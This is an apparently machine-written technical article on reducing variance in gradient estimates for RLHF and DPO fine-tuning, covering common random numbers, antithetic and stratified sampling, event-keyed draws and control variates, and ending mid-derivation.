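# Variance reduction for noisy gradient estimates in preference-based fine-tuning

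## Preference-based fine-tuning and the noise in its gradients

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a generative model, such as a chatbot or image generator, to produce outputs that people prefer or that score well on a reward that stands in for human preferences. It usually follows pretraining on a large body of text or images and supervised training on good examples. Developers collect judgments about which of two outputs is better, then adjust the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, in many small steps.

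Each training step follows a gradient, which lists how fast the training objective changes as each parameter changes. Nobody can compute this gradient exactly, because it is an average over all the prompts the model might receive and, in many methods, all the responses it might write. Training programs instead estimate it from a small random sample, so the estimate varies from sample to sample. Variance reduction methods make these estimates vary less. They predate their use in preference-based fine-tuning, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys five decades of work on the problem, much of it from queueing theory and option pricing.

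### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, of which an annotator has marked one, $y_w$, as better and the other, $y_l$, as worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe, in which a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning writes both responses and human labelers choose between them. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in most of the popular current datasets, a strong AI model chooses instead.

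To turn choices into something a computer can optimize, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Every response has a hidden numerical reward $r^*(x,y)$, and the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$, also called the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the better response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Since only the gap matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. The labels are random even if the rewards are fixed. At a gap of 1, about 27 labels in 100 go to the worse response.

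It is unclear how well the Bradley-Terry model fits real judgments. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that the model comes from matching players in games, and that its use for language models needs a separate justification because annotators compare only a few responses. They provide part of that justification, a convergence rate for neural networks that learn rewards this way. A single Bradley-Terry reward also treats disagreement between annotators as random noise, even when they disagree because they want different things.

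### RLHF and the score-function gradient

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that outputs one number for a prompt and response, by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. They then train the language model, written $\pi_\theta$ and often called the policy, to maximize

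$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses, and $\beta$ sets its weight. This approach dates back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which people chose among four candidate texts and a similar penalty kept the policy from moving too far from the original model. In practice, programs include the penalty in the reward, $R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common token-by-token form, which applies the penalty at each token and adds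 the reward model's score at the end of the response.

Differentiating $J$ is awkward because $\theta$ acts mainly through which responses the model writes. The way round this rests on an identity from school calculus, $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. For one prompt,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

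(The penalty inside $R$ also depends on $\theta$, but the extra term this adds averages zero.) The right-hand side is an average over responses, so we can estimate it by sampling a few, multiplying each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and taking the mean. This is called the score-function gradient because statisticians call $\nabla\log\pi$ the score. Reinforcement learning researchers call it the policy gradient or REINFORCE. A rollout is one sampled response together with its reward.

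The gradient estimate is unbiased, but any single estimate can be far from the true gradient. Take a model with one parameter that answers a question correctly with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$, earning a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct rollout contributes $1-p$ to the gradient estimate and a wrong one contributes nothing, so the true gradient is $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.5$ the true gradient is 0.25, but each rollout gives either 0.5 or 0, a standard deviation of 0.25. At $p=0.1$ the true gradient is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.27, three times as large. Lambert identifies the same two causes of noise in real training: small sets of rollouts and sparse rewards, where most outcomes are 0 or 1. The usual first remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward before multiplying it by the gradient of the log-probability.

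### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the reward model and of the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution for any reward $r$,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the gap $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the preference score,

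$$s_\theta = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right],$$

which measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred response than the reference model does. The DPO loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(s_\theta)$. Its gradient, in the compact form that Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives line by line, is

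$$-\,\sigma(-s_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta s_\theta, \qquad \nabla_\theta s_\theta = \beta\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

A step against this gradient raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-s_\theta)$ scales the gradient for each pair. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every score is 0 and every weight is one half. The weight falls to about 0.05 for a pair with a score of 3, which the model ranks firmly the right way, and rises to about 0.95 for a pair with a score of −3. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight, the language model could degenerate.

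An ordinary language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. All four log-probabilities in the preference score can therefore be computed exactly, with no further sampling once the batch of pairs is chosen.

### Models without an exact likelihood

Diffusion models lack this convenience. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes them as starting from a process that gradually corrupts data into noise, then learning a second process to reverse it. A finished image may have emerged along any of an enormous number of noisy paths, and computing its exact probability would require a sum over all of them. Masked diffusion language models have the same problem. They write by filling in masked words over several passes, and many different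 orders could have produced the same text.

Training programs therefore use a stand-in, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, a study of preference training for an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion language model, write it as

$$\mathcal{B}_\pi(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t}\big[\ell_\pi(y_t, t, y\mid x)\big] \;\le\; \log\pi(y\mid x).$$

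To get one sample of the ELBO, the program draws a random time step $t$ between 0 and 1, which sets how heavily to corrupt the response. It then masks random words or, for an image, adds random noise. The term $\ell_\pi$ measures how well the model restores the original, and the ELBO is its average over both random choices. For a well-trained model in continuous time, the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood is negligible, but in practice the ELBO has to be estimated from only a few samples. In DPO, four ELBOs replace the four log-probabilities, so the preference score becomes a noisy estimate. Because the loss is a nonlinear function of this score, the noise can bias the gradient as well as add variance.

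### Bias, variance and the arithmetic of averaging

Let $g$ be a gradient estimate, a vector with one entry per parameter. Its bias is the gap between its mean and the true gradient, $\mathbb{E}[g] - \nabla J$. Its variance is the expected squared distance from its own mean:

$$\mathbb{V}[g] = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|g - \mathbb{E}[g]\big\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(g).$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix $\operatorname{Cov}(g)$ contains the variance of each entry of $g$, so its trace is the total variance over all parameters. The expected squared error of the estimate is the squared length of the bias plus this total variance. Mohamed and colleagues explain that standard theory can guarantee that training converges when the estimate is unbiased, and that low variance permits larger steps and may reduce the number needed.

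Averaging $n$ estimates $g_1,\dots,g_n$ with the same distribution gives

$$\mathbb{V}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i\Big] = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \mathbb{V}[g_i] + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i-\mathbb{E}g_i)^\top(g_j-\mathbb{E}g_j)\big].$$

If the draws are independent, every term in the second sum is zero and the variance is $\mathbb{V}[g]/n$. The typical error is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. In the one-parameter example, reducing the standard deviation to a quarter of the true gradient takes 16 rollouts at $p=0.5$ and 144 at $p=0.1$.

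The cross terms return whenever the parts of an estimate depend on one another. A response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, and *COPC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, splits the variance of that sum into the variance of each token's term plus the pairwise cross terms, without assuming independence. *VL Norm* (2025) generated 128 responses to each mathematics question it tested and measured the squared distance of each response's gradient from the mean of the 128. This distance grew roughly in proportion to the response's length, as one would expect if the cross terms were small, although the measurements cover only a handful of questions and a few layers of one network.

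Responses to the same prompt are another case of dependence. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, consider a budget of $B$ rollouts spread over prompts, with $m$ rollouts each, and show that

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b,$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance among responses to one prompt and $\Sigma_b$ the covariance between the average gradients of different prompts. Eight rollouts from each of eight prompts are worth less than one rollout from each of 64. If the within-prompt variance were four times the between-prompt variance, the concentrated batch would have 2.4 times the total variance of the spread-out one. Choi and colleagues compared $m=1$ with $m=8$ on a 7-billion-parameter model, holding the number of rollouts and the baselines fixed. The batches with eight rollouts per prompt consistently had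 the higher variance, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several subjects than when they were all mathematics.

### Where the noise comes from

Preference training has at least five sources of randomness. The training program samples prompts or preference pairs, and the model samples responses. Preference labels can vary between annotators, or from day to day with the same annotator. A diffusion model's likelihood is estimated from a few random time steps and masks. Finally, the environment outside the model may be random. For example, an agent that browses the web can take the same action twice and see different pages, and a language model used as a grader can give the same answer different scores. This last source is mostly absent from plain text generation, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result.

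The families of methods differ in which of these they have, and in when the dice fall.

| Method | Prompts or pairs | Responses | Labels | Likelihood | Environment or grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, ordinary language model | every step | every step | frozen in the reward model | exact | none with a fixed reward model |
| Reinforcement learning for agents | every step | every step | none, or frozen in the reward model | exact | every step |
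| DPO, ordinary language model | every step | frozen in the data | frozen in the data | exact | none |
| Online DPO, ordinary language model | every step | every step | every step | exact | none beyond the label |
| DPO, diffusion model | every step | frozen in the data | frozen in the data | estimated at every step | none |

In online DPO (fourth row), the current model generates new responses during training, and a judge labels them immediately.

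Because the labels are frozen, a label that was wrong when the dataset was made is wrong in the same way each time training returns to that pair, so the error does not average out over steps. It is noise relative to the whole population of possible annotators, but it is part of the target for the training run, and better gradient estimation cannot remove it. In some datasets, chance plays no part in the labels. Lambert reports that in the preference data for the models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, a large model wrote every preferred response and a much smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one. The label then depends only on which model wrote each response, and it can still be wrong for a particular pair.

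### Avoidable variance

A large enough batch can reduce any gradient variance, but it takes more compute. The more interesting kind is avoidable variance, which a change of method can remove with about the same compute and without changing the expected gradient. Doubling the number of rollouts does not qualify as such a change because it takes too much extra compute. Clipping unusually large gradients reduces variance with almost no extra compute, but it generally changes the expected gradient and so introduces bias.

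For DPO on a masked diffusion model, Zhu and colleagues show that the variance of the estimated loss over a batch of $m$ pairs is $\frac{1}{m}(V_{\mathrm{data}} + V_{\mathrm{pref}})$, where $V_{\mathrm{data}}$ comes from which pairs the batch contains and $V_{\mathrm{pref}}$ comes from the sampling of time steps and masks. They call $V_{\mathrm{data}}$ irreducible and try to reduce $V_{\mathrm{pref}}$, using some methods that require more computation and some that don't.

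The noise from drawing pairs independently from a dataset can fairly be called "irreducible", but a different choice of data can sometimes reduce it. The experiment by Choi and colleagues shows that spreading the same number of rollouts over more prompts lowers the variance without changing the expected gradient. This may require extra computation, however. Their comparison used a baseline for each prompt computed from eight additional rollouts, which a training run would have to generate. The alternative is to train a second large network to predict the baseline, which by their account roughly doubles memory use and the computation needed for optimization. Whether the method has "about the same cost" therefore depends on what a training run already has available.

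### Variance that carries the signal

Gradient variance is easy to confuse with reward variance, the variance of rewards across the responses to one prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns against this confusion in a footnote. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random responses, so it measures how well a reward model distinguishes between the responses the policy is likely to write. When it is low, the RLHF objective is nearly flat. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power $-\tfrac{1}{3}$, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. The analysis assumes exact gradients, so better estimation cannot remove this slowdown, which occurs because the gradient itself is small. In experiments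 on models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy reward with higher variance sometimes trained a better model than the true reward did.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, apply the idea to DPO. They compute the probability that one response beats another for many pairs of responses to the same prompt, and call the spread of those probabilities preference variance. It is low for a prompt like "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets much the same reply every time, and high for a request for help with hacking a computer, which may meet with refusal or compliance. The length of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. This is only an upper limit, so high preference variance does not guarantee a useful prompt, but prompts with high preference variance did prove more useful in the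 experiments. With the original annotations of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, training on the tenth of prompts with the highest preference variance gave better results than training on the full dataset.

The two kinds of variance are connected. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on models that reason about images, derives a lower limit on expected progress that rises with a prompt's reward variance, and finds that reward variance also governs the spread of the stochastic gradients. Prompts that are more useful for training would then also give noisier gradients. But the link cannot be exact in every case. In the one-parameter example, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, which is also the true gradient, and both are largest at $p=0.5$. If a baseline of 0.5 is subtracted from the reward there, a correct rollout contributes $0.5\times0.5$ and a wrong one contributes $(-0.5)\times(-0.5)$.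 Every rollout then gives exactly 0.25, the true gradient, so the gradient estimate has no variance even though the rewards vary as much as before.

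## Common random numbers, antithetic pairs and coupling

A training program makes most of its random draws itself, so it can control how they depend on one another. A coupling is a way of making two or more draws jointly without changing the distribution of each one. Independent draws are the simplest coupling, and using one draw twice is another. Because each draw keeps its distribution, each estimate built from it keeps its mean, and so does any sum or difference of those estimates. The variance of the sum or difference can change, so a coupling that lowers it without extra computation removes avoidable variance.

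### The variance of a difference and of an average

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two estimates with means $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$. Expanding the square gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big((X-\mu_X)-(Y-\mu_Y)\big)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}X + \operatorname{Var}Y - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y),$$

where the covariance is the average product of the two errors. The averaging formula for $n$ estimates, with $n=2$, gives the matching results for a sum and an average:

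$$\operatorname{Var}(X+Y) = \operatorname{Var}X + \operatorname{Var}Y + 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y), \qquad \operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{X+Y}{2}\Big) = \frac{1}{4}\operatorname{Var}(X+Y).$$

Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, point out that the systems under study fix the two variances, while the person running the simulation controls the covariance. Errors that tend to agree cancel in a difference but add up in an average, so positive correlation helps when estimating a difference and negative correlation helps when estimating an average.

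Suppose each estimate has variance 10, so that the covariance is ten times the correlation.

| Correlation | Variance of the difference | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 0 (independent) | 20 | 5 |
| −0.9 | 38 | 0.5 |

The right sign cuts the variance tenfold in both cases, and the wrong sign almost doubles it. The formulas also hold for gradients, with each variance and covariance summed over all parameters.

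A single calculation can benefit from sharing random draws between some terms and using separate draws for others. *Sparse Mean Localization by Information Theory* (Díaz, 2017) estimated the mean of a quantity of the form $A(\xi_1,\xi_2) - B(\xi_1) - B(\xi_2)$, where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are random noise vectors, and compared three ways of using the same number of draws. The best way used separate draws for the two $B$ terms, because their errors add up, and reused those draws in $A$, because the $B$ terms are subtracted from it. Using one draw for both $B$ terms raised the variance.

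### Common random numbers and antithetic pairs

Common random numbers couple the two sides of a comparison by using the same random draws for both. *Cord* (2026), a paper on how masked diffusion language models choose what to fill in next, uses them to compare the rewards of different decoding settings on the same prompt. Let $r(\zeta,u)$ be the reward under setting $\zeta$ when the random numbers that pick the words are $u$, and let $m(u)$ be its average over settings. With separate random numbers $u$ and $u'$, the difference between two rewards contains the term $m(u)-m(u')$, which reflects only the luck of the draws. Sharing the random numbers makes this term zero and lowers the variance of the difference by $2\operatorname{Var}[m(u)]$. This amount is never negative, so sharing cannot increase the variance when the program picks both settings independently from the same distribution, as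 it does here, though it could for two particular settings.

Antithetic pairs are a coupling used to reduce the variance of an average. If $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so is $1-U$, and if $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero, $-\varepsilon$ has the same distribution. A program can run the same calculation on both members of a pair and average the results. Adewunmi and Aickelin (2013), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques*, describe the aim as offsetting a result that is too low with one that is too high. For example, averaging $U^2$ over two independent draws gives a variance of about 0.044, while averaging $U^2$ and $(1-U)^2$ gives about 0.0056, one eighth as much. But for $(U-\tfrac12)^2$, which has the same value at $U$ and $1-U$, the second calculation adds no information, so the average has twice the variance of one over two independent draws.

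It is tempting to use both couplings at once when comparing two systems. Run each system on $u$ and on its opposite, calling the results $X_1, X_2$ for one system and $Y_1, Y_2$ for the other. The covariance between the two differences is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_1-Y_1,\,X_2-Y_2) = \operatorname{Cov}(X_1,X_2)+\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)-\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,Y_2)-\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,X_2).$$

All four covariances on the right are normally negative. The first two lower the variance of the average difference, but the last two are subtracted, so they raise it. *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* identifies these cross-correlations as the drawback of combining the two techniques. It finds that neither technique alone nor the combination is always best, and recommends choosing after some pilot runs.

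### When shared draws help

Sharing draws between two systems gives positive correlation when both respond to the draws in the same direction. Suppose $f$ and $g$ are both increasing functions of a random number $U$, and let $U'$ be an independent copy of $U$. Then $f(U)-f(U')$ and $g(U)-g(U')$ never have opposite signs, so their product is never negative. The mean of that product is $2\operatorname{Cov}(f(U),g(U))$, so the covariance cannot be negative. The same argument shows that the antithetic pair $f(U)$ and $f(1-U)$ cannot have positive covariance, since $f(1-U)$ falls as $U$ rises. Glasserman and Yao extend the result for shared draws to long sequences of draws. They also show that if every step is increasing, no other way of linking each draw in one simulation to its counterpart in the other gives a higher covariance.

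Their other condition is continuity, meaning that similar systems fed the same draws should produce similar results. Let $L(\theta)$ be the result of a simulation with parameter $\theta$, and consider the variance of $L(\theta+h)-L(\theta)$ as $h$ shrinks. With independent draws, Glasserman and Yao can guarantee only that this variance stays bounded, and in general it does not shrink. With shared draws, it goes to zero if $L$ is continuous. It falls at least as fast as $h^2$ if $L$ is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the change in $L$ is at most a constant times the change in $\theta$ (the constant may differ from run to run).

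This matters for estimating slopes because dividing the difference by $h$ divides its variance by $h^2$. *Simulation-Based Optimization with Stochastic Approximation Using Common Random Numbers* considers optimizers that estimate gradients from such differences. Without shared draws, their error after $k$ steps shrinks at best like $k^{-1/3}$, but shared draws can improve this to $k^{-1/2}$. At the faster rate, cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many steps instead of 1,000 times.

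Sharing random numbers works well for comparing a trained model with its reference model, at least early in training, because the trained model starts as an exact copy. Estimating a response's likelihood under both models from the same random corruptions gives a difference of exactly zero at the start, whereas independent corruptions leave the full noise of both estimates in the difference.

A sampled word does not change smoothly with the model's probabilities. Suppose a model picks "yes" when a uniform random number $U$ is below $p$, and training raises $p$ from 0.50 to 0.51. If the same $U$ is used before and after training, the choice changes only when $U$ falls between those two values, so the difference between the outcomes has a variance of about 0.01, compared with about 0.5 for independent draws. This variance shrinks in proportion to the change in $p$, rather than to its square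 as it would for a smooth function. In a long text, one changed word can also alter everything after it.

Glasserman and Yao's main advice is to look at what happens when events change order. They prove that sharing random numbers helps in simulations where no event cancels another already under way and the order of events doesn't affect which events can happen next. A single queue served in order of arrival has both properties. Later arrivals or slower service can only delay departures, so two such queues respond to the same draws in the same direction.

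A queue with two types of customers can violate the second property, because the order of arrival determines the order of service. If customers of one type arrive sooner, they delay those of the other type, and sharing draws may then increase the variance of a comparison. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, found negative correlation, and so higher variance, in experiments with a typical inventory model. Adewunmi and Aickelin tried common random numbers, antithetic pairs and control variates on simulations of a factory, a call centre and a distribution warehouse, and only control variates reduced variance in all three.

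For averages over many independent pairs, one can check whether sharing random numbers helped by using the paired runs alone. Coupling leaves $\operatorname{Var}X$ and $\operatorname{Var}Y$ unchanged, so one can estimate both from these runs and compare their sum with the observed variance of the difference. Adewunmi and Aickelin also repeat the textbook warning that the only way to find out is to run the simulation again without sharing, but this seems too pessimistic for such averages.

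Paired outcomes can remain highly correlated even when the shared seed governs an entire training run. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained tax policies in a simulated economy of 100 households, with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. If both sides have about the same variance, $r$ paired runs with correlation $\rho$ give the same precision as $r/(1-\rho)$ independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.9 each paired run replaces ten independent runs. In one comparison, the basic income lowered wealth inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, by 0.039. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, and from −0.097 to 0.018 when the same runs were treated as independent. Sharma suspects that the seed largely determines which of a few broad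 tax regimes the training settles into, and that the basic income changes only the details. If so, pairing would help less with a change large enough to alter the regime.

### Event-keyed draws

The usual way to share draws is to start both runs from the same seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence a random number generator will produce. This works only if both runs use the sequence in the same way. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, show how this fails in a small epidemic model. In the run without a vaccine, the first random number decides that person 1 catches the disease, the second sets the incubation time, and the third decides whether person 2 catches it. In the other run, the vaccine protects person 1, so the program doesn't need an incubation time and uses the second number for person 2 instead of the third. Vaccinating person 1 can therefore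 change whether person 2 falls ill, although nothing in the model connects them.

Each run is still a valid simulation, but the comparison is less precise because the two runs no longer use the same random numbers for the same events. The covariance between their results may drop to zero or even become negative. An older remedy, which Glasserman and Yao support with theory, is to give each type of event its own stream of random numbers, but the same mismatch can still occur within a stream. According to Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, most epidemic simulations that track individuals use a single random number generator for everything.

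Event-keyed draws solve the problem by tying each random number to an event instead of a place in a sequence:

$$U_e = g(\text{seed},\ \text{identifier of event } e).$$

Here $g$ is a counter-based generator, a function that scrambles its inputs into a random-looking number and always returns the same output for the same inputs. With a key such as "infection, person 2", person 2 gets the same number in both runs whatever happens to person 1, and an event that occurs in only one run uses a number that the other run never uses. This adds little computation. Buffalo and colleagues cite tests in which one common counter-based generator was about 5% faster than a standard sequential one and another took about twice as long, not counting the work of computing the keys. To check that the draws match, they suggest adding a placebo vaccine that uses random numbers but protects nobody. If the results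 change, the same events are not getting the same numbers in both runs.

The modeller still has to decide which events count as the same across runs. Suppose a patient meets one health worker in the first run and a different one in the second. The key can name the appointment, so that the patient has the same luck with either worker, or it can name the pair of people, so that a new worker means a new draw. Both choices are valid, but for different questions. A similar choice arises in reinforcement learning for agents when two rollouts take different numbers of steps.

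### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling spreads several draws evenly over the range of possible values. To draw $n$ time steps between 0 and 1, a program divides the range into $n$ equal parts, called strata, and makes one uniform draw in each:

$$t_i = \frac{i-1+U_i}{n}, \qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

If the program assigns the strata in random order, each draw taken alone is still uniform between 0 and 1, but the draws depend on each other because no two can fall in the same stratum. Stratified sampling is therefore a coupling, and like antithetic pairs it is meant for averages. Ben-Ameur, L’Ecuyer and Lemieux (2004), in *General Antithetic Transformations and Control Variables*, treat antithetic pairs as one member of a large family of dependent draws that includes Latin hypercube sampling, which stratifies several variables at once.

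The variance of a function $f(t)$ has two parts, the variance within strata and the variance between the strata's means. Stratification removes the second part:

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac1n\sum_i f(t_i)\Big) = \frac1n\Big(\operatorname{Var} f(t) - \text{variance of the stratum means}\Big).$$

Taking one draw from each of $n$ equal strata never gives a higher variance than taking $n$ independent draws, whether or not $f$ is increasing. For $f(t)=t$ and four strata, the variance is 16 times lower. The reduction is small if $f$ varies mostly within strata, or if most of the noise comes from something other than $t$.

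Diffusion models look like a good place to use these techniques. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) finds that most of the variance in an ELBO estimate comes from the random time step, and less from the choice of masked tokens. Since the loss follows a simple curve over time, the paper recommends estimating its integral from the loss at fixed time steps. This removes the variance from sampling time steps but adds a bias that depends on the shape of the curve, whereas stratified random steps avoid that bias but keep some of the variance.

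### "Antithetic sampling" in papers on diffusion language models

Several papers on diffusion language models call common random numbers "antithetic sampling". In LLaDA 1.5, Zhu and colleagues use the term for giving the trained model and the reference model the same time steps and masked text. They write that the classical method of antithetic variates inspired their theorem, but they describe that method as sharing randomness to reduce the variance of a difference, which is the definition of common random numbers. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) repeats the name. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), Ou, Han and colleagues also use it for sharing masks between two models, and attribute the benefit to negative correlation. *Cord* uses the standard name.

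The preference score subtracts the reference model's ELBO from the trained model's, so using the same random draws for both reduces noise only if the two estimates are positively correlated. One could defend the name "antithetic" by writing the difference as $X+(-Y)$, because $X$ and $-Y$ are negatively correlated when $X$ and $Y$ are positively correlated. The method is the same under either name, but a reader who took "antithetic" literally might give the two models opposite masks, which would probably make the difference noisier. Opposite masks, which hide each word in exactly one of two copies, are for averaging estimates from a single model, a technique that Ou and colleagues list separately as "coupled sampling".

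### Fresh draws and fixed draws

A program that shares noise within a comparison can draw new noise for the next comparison, or it can use the same noise every time. Yu and Gao (2025), in *Improving Compositional Generation with Diffusion Models Using Lift Scores*, tested both. A lift score measures how much better a diffusion model can remove noise from a sample $x$ when it knows a condition $c$, such as a description of the sample:

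$$\text{lift}(x\mid c) \approx \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\big[\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\|^2 - \|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\|^2\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the sample with noise $\varepsilon$ added at time step $t$, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of that noise, without the condition in the first term and with it in the second. For a single condition, a positive score means that the sample fits, so the program keeps it. Yu and Gao estimated the score over varying numbers of trials on artificial two-dimensional data. They compared separate noise for the two terms, noise shared by both terms but redrawn in each trial, and a single noise draw shared across all trials.

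Results with new shared noise in each trial were mostly robust to the number of trials, and Yu and Gao made this method their default. With separate noise, accuracy rose as the number of trials grew, as expected if variance were the only problem. But accuracy fell slightly with more trials under both kinds of sharing. They hypothesize that sharing introduces a bias that makes the program reject too many samples.

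For noise that is new in each trial, this can't be a bias in the estimated score, because the score is an average difference and sharing leaves its mean unchanged. The cutoff at zero may be responsible instead. The score is itself only an approximation, so some good samples probably have true averages just below zero. A noisy estimate accepts some of them by luck, and a precise one rejects them all. A single fixed draw does have a lasting error. If $D(t,\varepsilon)$ is the difference inside the expectation, the variance after $n$ trials with new time steps but the same noise is

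$$\operatorname{Var}_\varepsilon\big(\mathbb{E}_t[D\mid\varepsilon]\big) + \frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\operatorname{Var}_t(D\mid\varepsilon)\big].$$

More trials shrink only the second term. The first comes from chance in that one noise draw, and it remains, much as a wrong label remains in a fixed preference dataset.

Sharing random draws between two estimates, even when the draws are fresh each time, is only guaranteed to preserve the means of their sums and differences. If $X$ and $Y$ have equal means and variance 10 each, the mean of $(X-Y)^2$ is 20 with independent draws and 2 with a correlation of 0.9. This effect arises in *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (2026), which adds noise inside a language model to measure how well the model keeps two inputs apart. It gives both inputs the same noise and averages the results over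 many fresh noise sequences. Its measure of overlap is nonlinear, so the shared-noise average is only a lower bound on the target overlap. Sharing draws can likewise change the mean of the DPO loss when the preference score is a noisy estimate.

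## Control variates and reward baselines in RLHF

A control variate is a second quantity, computed from the same random draws as the estimate, whose mean is already known. It is used to correct the estimate without changing the draws, as a coupling would. If the control variate usually rises and falls with the estimate and comes out above its mean, the estimate is probably too high as well, and the program can lower it. The baselines that RLHF programs subtract from rewards are control variates.

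### The optimal coefficient

Let $X$ be an estimate, $C$ a control variate with known mean $\mu_C$, and $c$ a fixed number. The corrected estimate is

$$X_c = X - c\,(C-\mu_C).$$

The correction averages zero, so $X_c$ has the same mean as $X$ for every $c$. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}X_c = \operatorname{Var}X - 2c\operatorname{Cov}(X,C) + c^2\operatorname{Var}C.$$

This is a quadratic in $c$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the optimal coefficient, and substituting that back gives the lowest variance this control variate can achieve:

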